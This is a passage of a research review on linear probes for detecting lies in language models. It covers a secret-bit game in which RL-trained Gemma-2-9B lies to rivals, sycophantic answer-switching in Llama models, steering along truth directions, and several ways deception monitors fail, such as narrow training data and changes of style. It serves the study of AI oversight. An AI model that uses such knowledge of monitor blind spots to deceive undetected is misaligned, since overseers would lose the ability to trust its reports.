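When the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1, whatever the model computes. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore has one of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so a very low AUROC for truth doesn't show that the truth is hidden or lost in the model.

Jayabahu found this score in Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning that rewarded lying to rivals. The model lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three runs, and had reached that score by layer 4 of 42. The two probe directions have a cosine of about 0.53 at the final layer, so the second set of probes isn't just the first with the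 sign reversed.

The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The probes may just read a copy of the bit, which the prompt states. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect from layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model had only been instructed to lie, and it lied on about 55 percent of rival trials. Reinforcement learning never produced a model that lied reliably in this version of the game.

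Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. In instructed Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally trials, one with the system prompt under test and one with a different wording. Both classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Their accuracy on honest behaviour therefore could not be used to predict which would fail.

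The overlap can also be partial. Many deception probes learn to distinguish prompts that ask for honesty from prompts that ask for lies. If the model lies at rate d_honest under the first and d_deceptive under the second, and the two are equally common, the instruction label matches actual lying at the rate

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

For Llama-3.1-8B in this game, the two rates were 0.118 and 0.688, so the labels agreed on only 78.5 percent of the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6 percent of the variance in probe performance to the wording of these instructions.

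### Steering in the secret-bit game

Jayabahu also steered Gemma-2-9B along both directions, and the direction that detected lies better had less effect on the model's answers. At layer 32 of the instructed model, on rival trials where the bit was 1, steering along the mixed direction varied the share of truthful answers between 37 and 52 percent, while steering along the ally-trained direction varied it between 16 and 93 percent. Choosing the direction with the larger effect would therefore have selected the ally-trained probe, which fails when the model lies.

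Jayabahu removed a direction, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. This doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, because a new probe could still read the bit perfectly after the removal, as in Jiang's experiments. Jayabahu leaves the causal question to future work.

An intervention could show whether a direction holds the secret bit or the coming answer, but only on rival trials. If we push the activation towards 1 while the model is answering a rival, the answer should become 0 if the direction holds the secret bit and the model still has to reverse it, or 1 if the direction holds the coming answer. With an ally, the answer should become 1 in either case. An experimenter who has rival trials for this test could also use them to train a mixed probe.

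In the instructed model, pushing towards 1 along either direction made the model answer 1 more often, as we would expect if the directions affect the upcoming answer. Jayabahu treats the cause as unresolved, because applying the same push on every trial may just bias the model towards one answer.

### General and specific truth directions

Training sets other than honest behaviour can also be too narrow. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

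To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question. They then asked the question again, adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's preferred answer as a lie.

The probes failed equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies in this case, because they went against the user's request. The result partly depends on that definition, since a perfect probe for literal truth would also fail, with an AUROC near 0.

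A single probe trained on all the data scored high on every set. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on a single kind of truth doesn't find it.

Ying and colleagues next looked for both general and specific directions by erasing information in stages. They first applied INLP to all the data to get several general directions. After removing those, they trained probes on one kind of truth at a time. Each new probe was accurate on its own kind but close to chance on the others. The procedure favours this outcome because it first removes what the kinds share. The result shows that specific directions can be found, but not that the model treats them as separate features.

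In a second experiment, they used LEACE to erase information about one kind of truth and then trained new probes. Those for the remaining kinds were still perfectly accurate on the kind they were trained on, but some no longer transferred to other kinds that earlier probes had handled. The sets of directions for different kinds of truth therefore seem to overlap partly.

Ying and colleagues tested which directions affect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers by steering the model at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the sycophancy direction lowered it even more.

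The directions that generalise best therefore didn't steer best. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be enough for monitoring, while control needs specific ones. But the effects are very small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by only 1.05. The test contains only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. The general direction also had to fit sycophancy, and it made the wrong answer more likely by a larger factor than the correct one.

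### How later training affects sycophancy probes

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four kinds of truth (all except ethics) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also further apart in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

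The probes were therefore already mediocre on sycophancy before the later training, which made them worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because in Pandey's experiment with Mistral-7B, training nearly eliminated sycophancy while probe transfer between the tasks stayed about the same.

They also found that a modified cosine between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well the first will work on the second's data (R² = 0.98). If w_A and w_B are the probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, it is

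w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe is nearly perfect on that data, so a probe that gives similar scores will almost inevitably do well too. The measure helps explain a failure once labeled examples are available, but it can't predict how a probe will handle a kind of lie for which nobody has yet collected examples.

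### Causal tests or better training data

A causal test is most useful when several features predict the label equally well in training but only some of them contribute to the model's answers, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It may also matter for a monitor that stays in use while developers keep training the model. In the toy model, further training could erase x1 after layer 3, and so break a detector that reads x1, without changing any answer. The loss of a direction that the answers depend on would be easier to notice.

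Such a test would not have caught the failure on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues' factual directions slightly improved factual answers, so they would probably have passed a causal test on facts. The direction for likely text in LLaMA-2 would also have passed, although it is a poor truth probe.

The remedy in these cases is training data in which truth does not match its stand-ins. This means adding negated statements for probes trained only on affirmative ones, and lies to rivals for the ally-trained probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that deception probes trained on neutral text failed when the style changed, and that adding four styles to the training data made them work on new styles too. These probes still detected whether the prompt called for deception, not whether the model had deceived anyone, so varying the style removed only one stand-in.

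Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used much more training data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The most complex probe, a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers obtained this result without showing that either model uses what the probe reads.

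To collect such data, a developer must know which lies to include, and may have no labeled lies from a model that has never been caught lying. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108.
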